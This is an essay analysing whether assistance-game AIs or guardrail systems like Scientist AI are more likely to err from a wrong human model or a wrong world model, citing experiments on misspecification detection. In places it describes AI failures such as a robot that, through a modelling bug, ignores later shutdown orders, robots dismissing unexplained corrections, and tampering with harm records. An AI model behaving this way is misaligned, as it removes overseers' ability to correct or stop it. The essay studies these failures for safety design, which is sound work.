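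A short description can avoid the storage limit, since the laws of physics might fit on a page and a program can contain its own source code. But the learner has to run a description to find out what it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a learner might know the true laws and starting conditions of its world and still work out their consequences only very roughly. The learner needs those consequences to apply Bayes' rule, so it would have the truth among its hypotheses and be unable to use it. The usable class is therefore the set of theories whose predictions the learner can calculate, which excludes any theory that simulates the learner along with everything around it.

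People can also make the learner's outputs wrong by reacting to them. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong. Similarly, suppose Scientist AI announces the probability that a bridge will jam tomorrow. If it announces more than 50 per cent, drivers go another way and the bridge jams on 10 per cent of days. If it announces 50 per cent or less, they use the bridge and it jams on 90 per cent of days, so any probability it announces will be wrong.

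A correct theory of these drivers is easy to write down. But to give the probability of a jam tomorrow, the theory also has to predict the announced forecast, which depends on the learner's posterior over all its theories, including this one. The problem is milder if the drivers' reaction varies gradually with the forecast. For example, if a forecast of p makes the probability of a jam 0.9 − 0.8p, a forecast of 0.5 is correct.

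Demski and Garrabrant also give the best defence of Bayes' rule when no theory in the learner's class is true. On any data, the learner's total log-likelihood is at most log(1 ÷ prior) below that of any theory in the class, where the prior is that theory's. In the coin example, the log-likelihood of the learner with theories A and B is never more than about 0.69 below A's, however many flips it sees.

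This guarantee is strong for average prediction but weak for disasters. Suppose a learner starts with equal priors on 1,024 theories, and one of them assigns probability 1 to an action being catastrophic. The guarantee allows the learner's total log loss to exceed that theory's by 6.9 nats, so it can hold even if the learner gave the catastrophe a probability of one in a thousand. Harm is also often hidden, and Demski and Garrabrant add that without realizability, estimates of hidden quantities may be bad and probabilities may be miscalibrated.

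### Learners that model each other

The world may also contain another learner of the same kind. If each tries to predict the other by simulating it, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither finishes.

Game theorists say that a player's prior has a grain of truth if it gives some probability to the strategies the other players actually use. This is realizability for games. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if players in a repeated game have such priors and respond optimally to their beliefs, they end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is difficult to find a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

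*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, then defects forever. The best response to any belief about these strategies is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response falls outside it.

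Their solution uses a reflective oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A reflective oracle answers questions such as whether a program outputs 1 with probability above one half, even when that program consults the oracle. If the true probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random, which removes the paradox.

In the bridge example, suppose the drivers ask the oracle whether the probability of a jam is above 50 per cent, and it answers yes on half of all days. The bridge jams on 10 per cent of the "yes" days and 90 per cent of the "no" days, which makes 50 per cent overall, so both answers are consistent. The answer is still of little use to a driver, who knows after hearing it that the probability is now 10 per cent if the answer was yes, or 90 per cent if it was no.

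Leike and colleagues (2016) use a reflective oracle to construct a class that contains every computable strategy as well as the Bayes-optimal strategies for that class. A learner's hypotheses can therefore include other learners as powerful as itself. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend the method to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent. So it is logically possible for a learner to have a true theory of a world that contains it.

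No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate one by building larger and larger tables of answers, checking each for consistency, and backtracking when it gets stuck. The answers get arbitrarily close to the right ones, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given moment, so a guardrail that relied on them might approve an action based on a preliminary answer. The search space is also enormous, with about 10^30 possible tables for only ten questions, although the program need not check them all.

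The solution also depends on exact ties. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A rational player randomizes only if both sides look exactly equally good. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that tiny random changes to the payoffs destroy such ties, and then the players almost surely fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class does not allow such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle can make the two values exactly equal. A neural network that approximates a posterior has no such oracle to make the values equal.

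Even with a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent may act badly if it doesn't know what game it is in. Leike and colleagues describe a prior that makes the agent nearly certain it will never get reward again if it departs from some fixed policy. As long as that policy goes tolerably well, the agent never departs from it, so it never discovers its mistake. Their remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent samples a theory from its posterior and acts on it for a while. This makes the agent explore, but an AI that must avoid irreversible harm can't explore freely.

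### How more data can make the guardrail less safe

The coin learner shows what can happen when the closest theory is wrong about harm. Its theories put the probability of heads at 0.4 (A) and 0.7 (B), but the coin is fair. Suppose the theories also predict how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Theory A puts that probability at 0.02 and theory B puts it at 0.30, while the true probability is 0.20.

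The guardrail uses the harm bound from Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper, with α = 0.1, and blocks any action whose bound exceeds 0.1. With half of the flips heads, its estimates change as follows:

| Flips | Posterior of B | Average estimate of harm | Harm bound | Decision by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.30 | Block |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.30 | Block |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Allow |
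| 100 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Allow |

At the start, both theories are plausible and the guardrail correctly blocks the action. By the 34th flip, B's posterior has fallen below 0.1, so the guardrail drops B and allows an action that is ten times as dangerous as its bound implies. A guardrail that used the average would have allowed the action by the 14th flip, so the cautious bound delayed the mistake by 20 flips. With a real fair coin the flips won't split evenly, but after 100 flips B will be out of the plausible set about three times in four.

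The flips favour A because it is closer to the truth about the coin, although B is much closer to the truth about harm. For each observed outcome of the action, the KL divergence from the truth is 0.298 for A and 0.026 for B. If the data included one outcome of the action for every three flips, B would be the closest theory overall. But nobody has tried the action, so only the flips determine which theory the data favour.

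The learner can recover after harm occurs, because each harmful outcome multiplies the odds for B by 15. After 100 flips, two harmful outcomes in a row would put B back in the plausible set. That might be acceptable if the harm is minor, but not if it can happen only once.

Bengio and colleagues describe a more realistic case in which the data can favour the wrong theory of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. While the recording works, both make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish them. If the recording fails, the data match the second theory's predictions. For example, if the first theory gives harm a 90 per cent probability and the record shows none, its odds against the second fall by a factor of about ten. With a small enough α, both theories stay in the plausible set until the recording first fails. If the first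 theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail could therefore block the first attempt to tamper.

### A smaller α or a richer class

With α = 0.001, the guardrail would still block the action after 100 flips but would drop B at the 104th. Each further thousandfold cut in α delays this mistake by about 103 flips. To keep B for a million flips, α would have to be about 10^−29,000, and the guardrail would then also keep a vast number of absurd theories. Giving the data a fixed, lower weight in each update also only delays the mistake. But when the true theory is in the class, a single small α protects it for the whole run.

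A richer class helps if it includes the truth. Suppose the class again includes the true theory, C, with its prior of one in a thousand, and C is also right about the harm. With α at 0.1, the guardrail still drops B at the 34th flip and allows the action. But at about the 198th flip, C enters the plausible set, the bound rises to 0.20, and the guardrail blocks the action from then on.

A hypothesis class can also become richer and still exclude the truth. If the learner adds a theory that assigns probability 0.49 to heads and 0.02 to harm, the learner will predict the coin better without predicting the harm any better.

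It is more useful to add theories that pair each prediction about the coin with each prediction about harm. This gives four theories, each with a prior of a quarter. None is true, but after 100 flips the two that assign heads a probability of 0.4 are equally probable, and one of them assigns harm a probability of 0.30. The guardrail keeps blocking the action because the flips no longer count as evidence about harm.

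This repair has a drawback, because a learner can predict the effect of an untried action only if its theories connect that action with things it has observed. If its class includes every combination, past data can't show whether a new action is dangerous or safe. The designer would have to know which connections to trust, and in the original example the learner relied on a false one.

### Sets of probabilities in place of single ones

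The partial theories that Bengio and colleagues hope to use would also avoid false connections, because a theory about the action could leave out the coin. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, is one way to write such theories down. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the set might contain every distribution in which heads has a probability between 0.35 and 0.65 and the action causes harm with a probability of at most 0.30. This set includes the true probabilities, 0.5 and 0.20, although the learner never listed those values.

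The learner assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, a condition called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. An infra-Bayesian agent values each policy by its worst expected result under any member of the set, and chooses the policy with the highest value. A guardrail built this way would use 0.30 and block the action. Its hypothesis class would not need to include the exact truth, but it would need a set that contains the truth. If the designer had wrongly assumed the risk was at most 0.05, the guardrail would have allowed the action.

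Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has them and sets where it doesn't.

Its update rule differs from Bayes' rule by carrying forward the reward the agent expected from outcomes that an observation rules out. Suppose that under one distribution rain has a probability of 0.5 and dry weather gives a reward of 10. After it rains, the agent keeps 0.5 × 10 = 5 as a fixed amount and weights rewards in the rain by 0.5. It then values an option with a reward of 4 in the rain at 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, the same as before it knew the weather. A final step rescales these values. This rule keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. If all its uncertainty is expressed as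 ordinary probabilities, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule, and in four simple gambling games the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

In another test, an agent chose between two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change at every step, perhaps because of an opponent. It knew only that the chance was between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. It always chose the second, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. This loses at most 0.3 per step compared with the best choice, whereas always choosing the first arm could lose 0.5. But the Bayesian agents it was compared with were certain of one extreme case from the start. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

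They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds 1 dollar, and an opaque box holds 10 dollars if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the opaque box is better on average than taking both if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent chose correctly above and below that accuracy. The test is relevant to a learner whose outputs influence other people, but the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

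In the test most relevant to safety, one arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also occasionally lost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with one. Regret here is measured against an agent that knows the world:

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
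|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most catastrophes without needing the right prior, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world gives up 0.4, so this regret equals 99 such choices. The agent kept avoiding the better arm because that arm might have been a trap.

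Aryal and colleagues call the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior misspecified, but its hypothesis class contained both safe and risky worlds, so only its weights were wrong. Their agent handles only small problems in which one choice does not affect the next. Their bound on its regret grows linearly with time, so it doesn't guarantee that the average loss per step will shrink. In all their tests of worst-case choice, they also gave the agent sets that contained the truth, so they did not test what happens when every set leaves it out.

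## Which error is likelier

Both models are almost certainly false, strictly speaking. Nobody chooses exactly by the Boltzmann rule or any other formula a designer has written down, and a learner inside the world can't calculate what an exact theory of that world predicts. It is more useful to ask how far each model is from the truth on the points that decide what the AI does. Those points are mostly which option the person prefers and by how much for an assistant, and the probabilities of harm close to its threshold for a guardrail.

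### How well human models predict people

The largest test of an assistance game so far takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025, *AssistanceZero*). A person has a particular house to build, and the assistant has to work out which of more than 10^400 possible houses it is. Each correct change to the blocks earns the pair a point, and each incorrect change loses them a point.

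The researchers compared eight human models for training the assistant. Two assumed that people pursue the reward almost optimally. One used reinforcement learning with added randomness, which approximates the Boltzmann rule, and the other used the planning method of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses over 18 sessions. The last three combined imitation with planning.

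The researchers scored each model by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that it gave to the action a person really took. Lower is better. They also let each model build houses alone and compared its speed with people's. The imitation rows in this table are for the versions that learned from all 18 sessions:

| Human model | Cross-entropy, person building alone | House built after 10 minutes |
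|---|---|---|
| Roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The scores are in natural logarithms, so 1.89 means that the imitation model typically gave a person's actual move a probability of about 15 per cent. The roughly Boltzmann-rational model scored 12.23, which means a probability of about one in 200,000. That is worse than guessing at random among the game's 20,000 or so actions, which would score about 10. Much of that failure is overconfidence, which a smaller β would reduce.

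The pure imitation model predicted single moves best, but its small errors added up. After 20 minutes it had built only 71 per cent of the house, compared with 95 per cent for people. Adding planning made its predictions slightly worse but brought its pace much closer to that of people.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst, and those trained with imitation and planning combined generally did best. This is some evidence against the usual rationality assumptions, although the trials used human models instead of real people, and six of the eight models came from the same recordings.

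Only one of these assistants then worked with real people. Sixteen participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an AI that had learned to imitate a human helper. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than when working alone. The assistant behaved in several ways that the theory of assistance games gives reason to hope for. For example, when a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others.

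So a fairly rough human model can support a useful assistant. But the goal in this experiment was fully specified, unlike what a person wants from a career or a medical treatment. Participants saw their house as a transparent blueprint on the screen. The researchers also knew the blueprint, so they could train the assistant on simulated sessions in which the right answer was always available and a misplaced block was clearly a mistake.

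The recordings are also evidence against a simplification in the formal game, which models a person's actions using only the current state and the person's goal. When the researchers removed the imitation model's memory of earlier moves, its cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13. People may have habits that the current state doesn't reveal, or the memory may help the model distinguish skilled builders from beginners.

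### Language models as stand-ins for people

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with a language model playing the human user. That would work well only if language models can reproduce the mistakes people make. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 with a large dataset of human decisions. The models overestimated people's rationality both when simulating their choices and when predicting them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match how people expect others to behave, which is more rationally than people really do.

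In an assistance game, this error means assuming too large a β. The AI would mistake too many of the human's slips for wishes. It would also obey too many stop orders, which is safer than obeying too few when harm is irreversible.

Those models date from 2024, and later results are mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs.

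*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares language models with people in experiments on business operations. The models reproduced the direction of people's biases. For example, when forecasting demand, they overreacted to news in stable conditions and underreacted in unstable ones. But on average their decisions were closer to optimal than people's. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) also describes language models as consistent and rational rather than as copies of human decision-makers.

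These later results suggest that a language model playing a human user would make too few mistakes. They don't show that newer models mispredict people, because a model that makes good choices itself may still correctly predict people's bad ones.

A model's choices may change in the same direction as people's but for a different reason. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 language models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some questions presented the purchase as a treat and others as routine. On average, the models chose the expensive product more than twice as often when it was presented as a treat, and people's choices shift in the same direction.

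According to the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues used, this happens because people shopping for a treat care less about price and more about quality. They varied prices and quality to test whether ten of the models showed the same shift, and found it in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and type of cue. A designer who checked only how often the models chose the expensive product would miss this, and might then mispredict how people respond to a price rise. But the comparison is with a theory of people, which could also be wrong.

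### Predicting a choice without knowing its purpose

As with the chess player, a model that predicts people perfectly may still not reveal what they want. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced what they call a foundation model of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that the evidence for this description is mainly that the model's outputs match people's results in a large collection of experiments. A system that doesn't think like a person could pass such a test as well as one that does. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even if the data didn't come from people.

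These critics want to know how the mind works. An assistance game needs something narrower, the probability of a person's action under each goal she might have. Models like Centaur don't provide this either, because they predict her action from the situation alone, so it remains unclear whether the action reflects her goals or an error.

Suppose a man can take 50 pounds for certain or flip a coin to win either 110 pounds or nothing. The flip is worth 55 pounds on average, but he takes the 50. He may dislike risk, or he may have miscalculated the average. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) lends some support to the second explanation. It used the internal representations of a language model trained on arithmetic, including expected-value calculations, to predict people's choices. The predictions were best when the probabilities and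 amounts in the training problems occurred about as often as they do in real life. This fits the hypothesis that many departures from rational choice are errors of calculation.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) instead fits people's choices with a version of prospect theory, a standard account of risky choice in which people value gains and losses unevenly and distort probabilities. Its parameters can describe the same man as cautious. An assistant should leave his choice alone if he is cautious and point out the error if he miscalculated, but it can predict accurately that he will take the 50 without knowing which is true.

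The same fit raises a problem for any human model with a single β. It estimates people's consistency separately for gains and losses, and the estimate is moderate for gains but close to zero for losses. An AI that learned β from choices about gains would therefore treat a choice between two losses as much stronger evidence of a person's preferences than it is. Many safety decisions are choices between losses. One fit to one set of gambles can't establish how people behave when the losses are serious, but it is a reason for a designer to check.

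### Good predictions from a wrong theory

It is easier to check whether a good predictor has the right theory of the world when the world's laws are known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would go next, using 109 million parameters and 20 billion tokens of data.

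It predicted the planets' positions very well in solar systems outside its training data, accounting for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation (an R² above 0.9999). Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumed the planets didn't move.

Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that already used masses and distances to predict orbits should learn the forces easily. They gave their network 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system and trained it to predict the rest, but its predictions were poor.

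In a larger test, they trained the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law the network's predictions followed. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three didn't include distance. As a check, they gave a much simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

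The five formulas do not necessarily mean that the network had learned five different laws. All five samples came from the same network's predictions, and a search for a short formula can give unstable answers when the predictions are messy. It is better established that excellent predictions of position had not made the forces easy to learn.

The team found a clue to what such networks learn instead when it trained others on moves from the board game Othello. When the team later had one of these networks reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, yet the incorrect board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept the distinctions it needed to predict the next move and lost others. A predictor that had learned about the world this way might fail to distinguish two situations that look alike in ordinary data, even if one leads to a disaster.

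In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed that the failure with the planets was avoidable. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so their network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network was given.

Given 100 past positions, the network represented the shape of each orbit almost perfectly, as Kepler did when he described the planets' paths as ellipses, but it represented the forces less well. Given only two, it represented the forces almost perfectly. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws because they show where a planet is and how fast it is moving.

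But the network with the longer view made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A designer who chose the more accurate network would have picked the one with the less fundamental theory. Kepler's ellipses work for a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, but would fail if another star passed close by. Knowing which law they were looking for also helped the researchers choose the right number of positions, an advantage nobody has with an unknown danger.

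These experiments are limited evidence about Scientist AI. Newton's theory was available to the network that saw 100 positions, since it could have ignored all but the last two, but training didn't find it. Scientist AI is also supposed to weigh explicit theories, and Newton's law is short enough to start with a high prior. Fornasiere and colleagues plan to make the system's predictions depend on causal hypotheses that people can inspect. If that works, a person could notice a law of gravity that left out distance. The orbit experiments are a reason not to treat accurate predictions as proof that the plan has worked.

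### Scientist AI also has to model people

A guardrail often has to predict what people will do in order to predict harm. For example, Fornasiere and colleagues want Scientist AI to predict whether a car that steers left will avoid a child crossing the road, which depends partly on where the child goes. To prevent misuse, they propose to stop members of the public from asking the system how agents would behave, but the system would still need to predict people's behavior for its own estimates.

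Much of Scientist AI's evidence about everything else also comes from people. LawZero calls the training data "contextualized" because claims in it are attributed to their sources. The system has to infer which claims are true. Fornasiere and colleagues note that people write for many purposes, including to persuade and entertain.

LawZero's description implies that the system needs a human model, though LawZero doesn't describe this as one. By Bayes' rule, a statement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that people would be more likely to make the statement if the claim were true. The system therefore has to assume or learn something about why people say what they do.

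Identically worded reviews can justify very different odds, depending on how they were produced. Suppose ten reviews call a solvent safe, and the system starts with even odds that it is safe. If reviewers independently approve 90 per cent of safe solvents and 30 per cent of harmful ones, each review triples the odds of safety, and ten bring them to about 59,000 to 1. If nine reviewers copied the first, the odds are only 3 to 1. If the manufacturer paid all ten to approve whatever it sold, the odds stay at 1 to 1.

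Scientist AI has an advantage here over an assistance game. Its designers treat some of its data as known, so it can compare what reviewers said about older solvents with what laboratories later measured. An assistant has no similar record of people's true rewards. But the comparison is least helpful for dangers that nobody has measured, and a source may be less honest about things that others can't check.

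The system must also predict how people would react to its answers, as the drivers did to the forecast about the bridge. Its designers intend to train it on questions about what would happen if it gave a particular answer, including answers it would not give. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that accurately estimating what would happen in these hypothetical cases is an open problem.

### When prediction doesn't need people's goals

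Defenders of Scientist AI can reply that it doesn't have to separate people's goals from their errors. To predict how many drivers will crash at a new junction, it has to estimate how many will miss the sign, but not whether they would rather look at their phones or are trying to watch the road and failing. An assistant does have to separate goals from errors, because it acts on its estimate of what people want.

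This reply holds if the harm can be identified without asking what anybody wanted, as a crash or a poisoning can, and if the system correctly predicts how people will behave after the proposed action. The second condition can be hard to meet when the action changes people's circumstances. But to meet it, the system has to know what causes people's behaviour, not which causes count as mistakes. In the canteen, it would have to know that moving the cake changes what the woman takes, but not whether the shelf was misleading her.

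The reply fails when harm depends on what people want. Suppose an AI sales agent plans to offer a man an expensive insurance policy, and a guardrail has to judge whether the sale would harm him. The guardrail may correctly predict that he will buy the policy, but the sale helps him if he wants the cover and may harm him if he is giving in to pressure. This is the same ambiguity an assistant faces. The guardrail could use the more pessimistic interpretation, if its theories include one, but it would then block many sales that customers want.

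For a decision that either design might face, a wrong human model seems the likelier error. An assistant needs an adequate theory of the relevant part of the world to predict the effects of its actions, and it must also separate the person's goals from her errors. A guardrail that judges only physical harm doesn't need to separate goals from errors. This doesn't make Scientist AI less likely to be wrong across all its uses, since a guardrail for a powerful AI may have to judge plans in chemistry or finance that no household assistant would consider. Nobody has yet measured how often Scientist AI's theories would be wrong about such plans.

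## Which error is harder to detect

Frequent errors would matter less if designers could find them before they did damage. Designers usually look for them with a predictive check, which compares new data with the data the model makes probable.

In the coin example, 50 heads in 100 flips made the learner almost certain of theory A, but only by comparison with theory B. A predictive check tests theory A against the flips themselves. If the probability of heads were 0.4, 50 or more heads in 100 flips would occur only 2.7 per cent of the time, and 500 or more in 1,000 flips would occur less than one time in a billion. So as such flips accumulate, the learner becomes surer of theory A, while the check gives stronger evidence that theory A is false.

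The check also works on the canteen example when the reward class has only two members. The AI became almost certain that the woman preferred cake by one unit. Someone with that preference and β = 1 would take cake on about 73 days in 100, and would have only about a 0.3% chance of taking it on 60 or fewer. The designer would learn that something in the model was false, but not which part.

If the reward class includes preferences of any strength, a preference for cake of 0.4 units predicts 60 cake days in 100, exactly as observed. The check therefore no longer detects an error, even though the AI still believes that she prefers cake when she actually prefers apples.

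A predictive check can test only claims about things that somebody observes. An assistant observes what a person does but never her reward, and as with the chess player, opposite goals can predict the same behaviour. For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues allow for two cases in their 2024 paper. The system may observe harm directly, in which case each observation changes the posterior. Or it may observe only what happened, while something else, such as a language model that encodes human preferences, classifies the outcome as harmful or not. In the second case, a predictive check can test the system's expectations about events but not the classification.

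Jewson describes an older method, sensitivity analysis, which needs no new data. The analyst repeats the inference with slightly different models and sees whether the conclusion changes. In the canteen, assuming half the real shelf effect instead of none changes the inferred preference from cake to apples. The designer would see that the answer depends on a number that the data don't supply, but would first have to suspect that the shelf affects choices. Jewson notes that analysts often just try the alternatives that come to mind, and that formal sensitivity analyses are rare.

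### A trial period of ten orders

In Milli and colleagues' test for missing features, a robot obeys its first ten orders whatever it infers from them. For each order separately, it then finds the reward that makes that order most probable and checks whether this reward would have led it to choose the ordered action. A maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always pass this check, since it obeys any first order that some reward in its class can explain. If its pass rate is clearly below 100 per cent, its reward class is probably missing features, and the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement.

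Suppose a robot considers only rewards based on time and fuel. It can take a short road, a long road, or a medium road that is halfway between them in time and fuel use. A woman orders it to take the medium road because that road passes her mother's house. The short road would be better if she wanted to save time and fuel, and the long road would be better if she wanted to waste them. No reward the robot considers explains her order, so the test counts the order as a failure. But if her mother lived on the long road and the woman ordered that one, the robot could explain the order by inferring that she likes to waste time and fuel. The test would then count a success, even though the robot is wrong about what she wants.

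In simulations, a robot with this test did better than an ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when its model was missing features, and just as well when none were missing. If the model includes only two features, some of the ten randomly drawn actions will usually lie in the middle of the others, like the medium road, and can never be best. With nine or more features, no action lies in the middle, so any single order fits some reward. A robot whose model includes nine of the ten features that matter to a person should therefore pass the test almost every time. Following the advice to give robots too many features rather than too few makes this test less able to detect the ones that are still missing.

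Ten orders are also a small sample. If the robot tolerates a failure rate of less than one in ten, a single unexplained order makes it obey permanently. Suppose the reward class is right, but 5 per cent of a person's orders are slips that no reward explains. About 40 per cent of robots would then switch to permanent obedience unnecessarily. If instead a missing feature made 5 per cent of orders unexplainable, about 60 per cent of robots would fail to detect the problem.

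The test also relies on how a maximum-likelihood robot treats first orders. Milli and colleagues write that they don't know of a similarly simple property for the Bayes-optimal robot, which is the one an assistance game calls for.

Carey objects that an AI that can test for some errors is still incorrigible if it has any other error. In Carey's example, a person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions during a trial period, but a programming error makes the robot treat the two as one. The robot predicts her choices perfectly because its model contains only one action for her to choose. After the trial period, it performs the worse action every time. If the better action was to shut down, it will ignore every later order to do so.

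This bug may be unlikely, but the objection applies to predictive checks in general, because a model that leaves out a distinction can't make a wrong prediction about it. The person would probably notice the change in behaviour straight away, but by then the robot would have passed its test and would no longer have to obey her.

### A robot arm that estimates β

A robot can also look for errors each time a person guides or corrects it. Designers usually fix β in advance, but the robot in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) infers it together with the reward. If no reward in the class explains what the person does, her behaviour looks almost random, and the best estimate of β is low for every reward. The robot treats a low β for every reward as evidence that her goal is missing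 from its reward class. Behaviour reveals only the product of β and the reward weights, so a low β could also mean that the weights were too large. To rule this out, the robot considers only sets of weights of the same overall size.

Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward class had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

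| Instruction to the person | Goal in the reward class? | Robot's inference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Right goal and a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for every reward |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop, from some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right goal from all 12 |

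The last two rows show how the method fails. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot could explain those paths by a goal already in its model, avoiding the laptop, so it had no reason to raise an alarm. In the last case, the robot's formula added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to the table at once. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like noise to the robot.

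For corrections during a task, the robot compares a push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount:

estimated β = k ÷ (2λ × (effort of the actual push − least effort needed))

Effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes it straight down and wastes little effort, so the estimate is high. Someone who turns the cup upright may also move it slightly towards the table, but does so inefficiently, so the estimate is low. In a trial with another 12 people, the estimates were significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting.

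The researchers had told these people what to correct, so they knew which corrections the robot should be able to explain. They used these corrections as labelled examples to learn which values of β suggest a missing goal. Designers can't collect labelled examples for a goal that nobody has thought of, so they have to hope the same values still apply.

### Noise or a missing goal

A low β alone doesn't show whether a person is clumsy or has a goal missing from the robot's hypotheses. In the canteen with two possible rewards, a robot free to choose β could fit the woman's choices exactly with a preference for cake and a β of about 0.4. An alarm set to go off whenever β fell below 0.5 would catch the robot's mistake about her, but it would also go off for a real cake-lover who chose carelessly.

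More data can help because slips tend to cancel out, as they did when all 12 demonstrations together showed that people wanted the cup near the table. A goal missing from the hypothesis class keeps affecting people's behavior in the same direction. Bobu and colleagues write that some reward may explain each input on its own, but that eventually no single reward will explain them all. They add that reaching that point takes much more input when the reward class is more expressive.

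But a systematic bias also pushes consistently in one direction. The shelf draws the woman towards the cake as steadily as a real wish for convenience would. So with enough data, a robot may detect that its model leaves out something systematic and still be unable to tell whether that is a goal to serve or an error to correct.

The robot's response to an alarm also matters. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys orders that it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working on a task with a person could stop and ask her what she means. But they also say that a robot doing its own task near a person may dismiss corrections that it can't explain. This prevents it from learning a false preference about the table from someone who only wanted the cup upright. Dismissing a serious objection would be wrong, because the robot would discard the best evidence that a goal was missing.

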